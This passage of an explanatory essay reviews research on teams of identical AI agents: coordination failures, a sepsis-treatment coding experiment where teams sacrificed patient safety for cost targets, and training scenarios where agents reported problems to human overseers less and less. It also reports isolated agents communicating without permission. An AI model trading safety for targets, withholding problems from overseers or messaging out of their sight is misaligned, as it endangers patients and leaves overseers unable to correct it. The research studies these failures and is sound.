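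Kim and colleagues' independent teams did worst on most tasks, while Avalon's eight separate agents did nearly as well as the company. The reason may be that Avalon used a selector, whereas Kim and colleagues' system joined the answers without comparing them. By their measure of how much extra work errors caused, errors grew 17-fold in independent teams and about fourfold in centralized ones. The effect on results was much smaller, as teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Still, the gap between independent and centralized teams suggests that one benefit of a centre is that it checks identical agents' answers before using them.

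Kim and colleagues also tried centralized teams whose workers could message one another directly. Coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8 to 12.4 percent. Avalon's companies also combine a centre with direct messages, but their model had practised using both.

### Somebody has to be responsible

Many teams fail because of how they are set up, even when each agent could do its part. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven popular systems. Teams failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks, depending on the system. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds, grouped under poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. In one simulated software company, making sure the CEO agent had the final say raised the success rate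 by 9.4 percent, with the same model in every role.

The failure rates are out of date because most of the teams ran on GPT-4-era models, but the types of failure are more likely to last. Cemri and colleagues argued, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models alone would not remove them all. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that nobody can use the list of failures to predict which ones a particular design will have, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds that one failure can have several causes that affect one another.

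A more recent experiment, reported in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), isolates one cause. A project manager and eight coders, all the same Claude model, had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The program couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice.

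Teams sacrificed patients' safety much more often than a single copy of the same model did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single copy's programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. But more capable models did not always make worse teams. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

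Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others could. Each coder had one part of the program to write, and no agent was responsible for the safety of the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient records, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed sepsis cases. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, the average gap between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to 4. This result is a correlation, and it relies on another AI model's judgments of what the agents had done. On the news task, the same differences in behaviour explained much less of the gap.

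The researchers then tried changing the organization. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, though the effect varied between models. The improvement was 32 points when the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. The researchers found no reliable benefit from peer review, a group chat, a rule that coders should take safety concerns to the manager, or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.

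The safety lead had the same weights as the other coders, so expertise doesn't explain its usefulness. It differed in having a clear responsibility and the decision rights to act on it. The coders who were all told they were responsible also had permission to fix problems anywhere in the program, so permission alone doesn't explain the difference. Apparently each copy can easily leave a shared duty to the others, even when all the copies have the same goal.

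The rule about going to the manager may have failed because the manager could read the files but not edit them. Avalon's leads, by contrast, also worked on the product. These are only two experiments, and the second used only Claude models. Still, both suggest that copies benefit more from a colleague who looks after the whole project than from a supervisor.

Roles can also help by limiting what an agent knows. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a document, another checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The third agent can notice a gap that someone who had read the sources might fill in without thinking. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, and documents went through an average of 4.3 rounds before the system accepted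 them. Waites did not compare the system with one whose agents could all see everything, so the results don't show how much the restriction helped. The system still illustrates a division of labour that depends on giving identical copies different contexts.

### Problems that stay inside the team

For a team like Avalon's, people are the layer above the CEO. Management by exception works only if the team tells those people about problems it should not settle alone. Zarov and colleagues tested whether it would, using three invented scenarios at different points in training. In the first, agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, engineers were under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, some agents urged others to join a cyberattack that would help them pass a test.

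The agents almost always refused to do anything harmful. None of the 2,400 agents in the first scenario took control, none joined the attack, and at least 99 percent of the engineers refused to sign. But the agents reported problems to people less often as training went on. Early in training, at least one agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run of the committee scenario. From the halfway point on, this happened in no more than 7 percent of runs. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report to the human evaluators fell from 77 percent to zero.

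The results of the safety report scenario are less clear. The share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68 percent to a low of about 36 percent, recovered fully, and finally slipped to 53 percent. The difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance.

Even at the end of training, about nine in ten agents in the committee scenario considered taking control and decided against it, so they had not simply stopped noticing. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. Helping a colleague could raise the team's score, but writing to an outsider took time and earned nothing. During the same training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. But without a version of the model trained to work alone, it is impossible to tell whether the shared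 reward caused the decline in reporting or whether any similar training would have done so.

Cooperation also depended on the situation. In one game, each of eight agents could hunt a stag, which paid well only if at least six of them chose it, or a hare, which always paid a smaller amount. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents reasoned that they could not be sure what the others would do, although all eight had the same weights. They did not talk more about their own interests than before. Copies of a model evidently don't always trust one another when they have separate payoffs.

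Real agents have also cooperated out of human sight. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other without permission. In Avalon's scenarios, the agents that kept quiet were mostly refusing to do harm, which makes their silence easy to overlook. A human supervisor who relied on their reports would hear about fewer problems as training went on, and might conclude that fewer were occurring.
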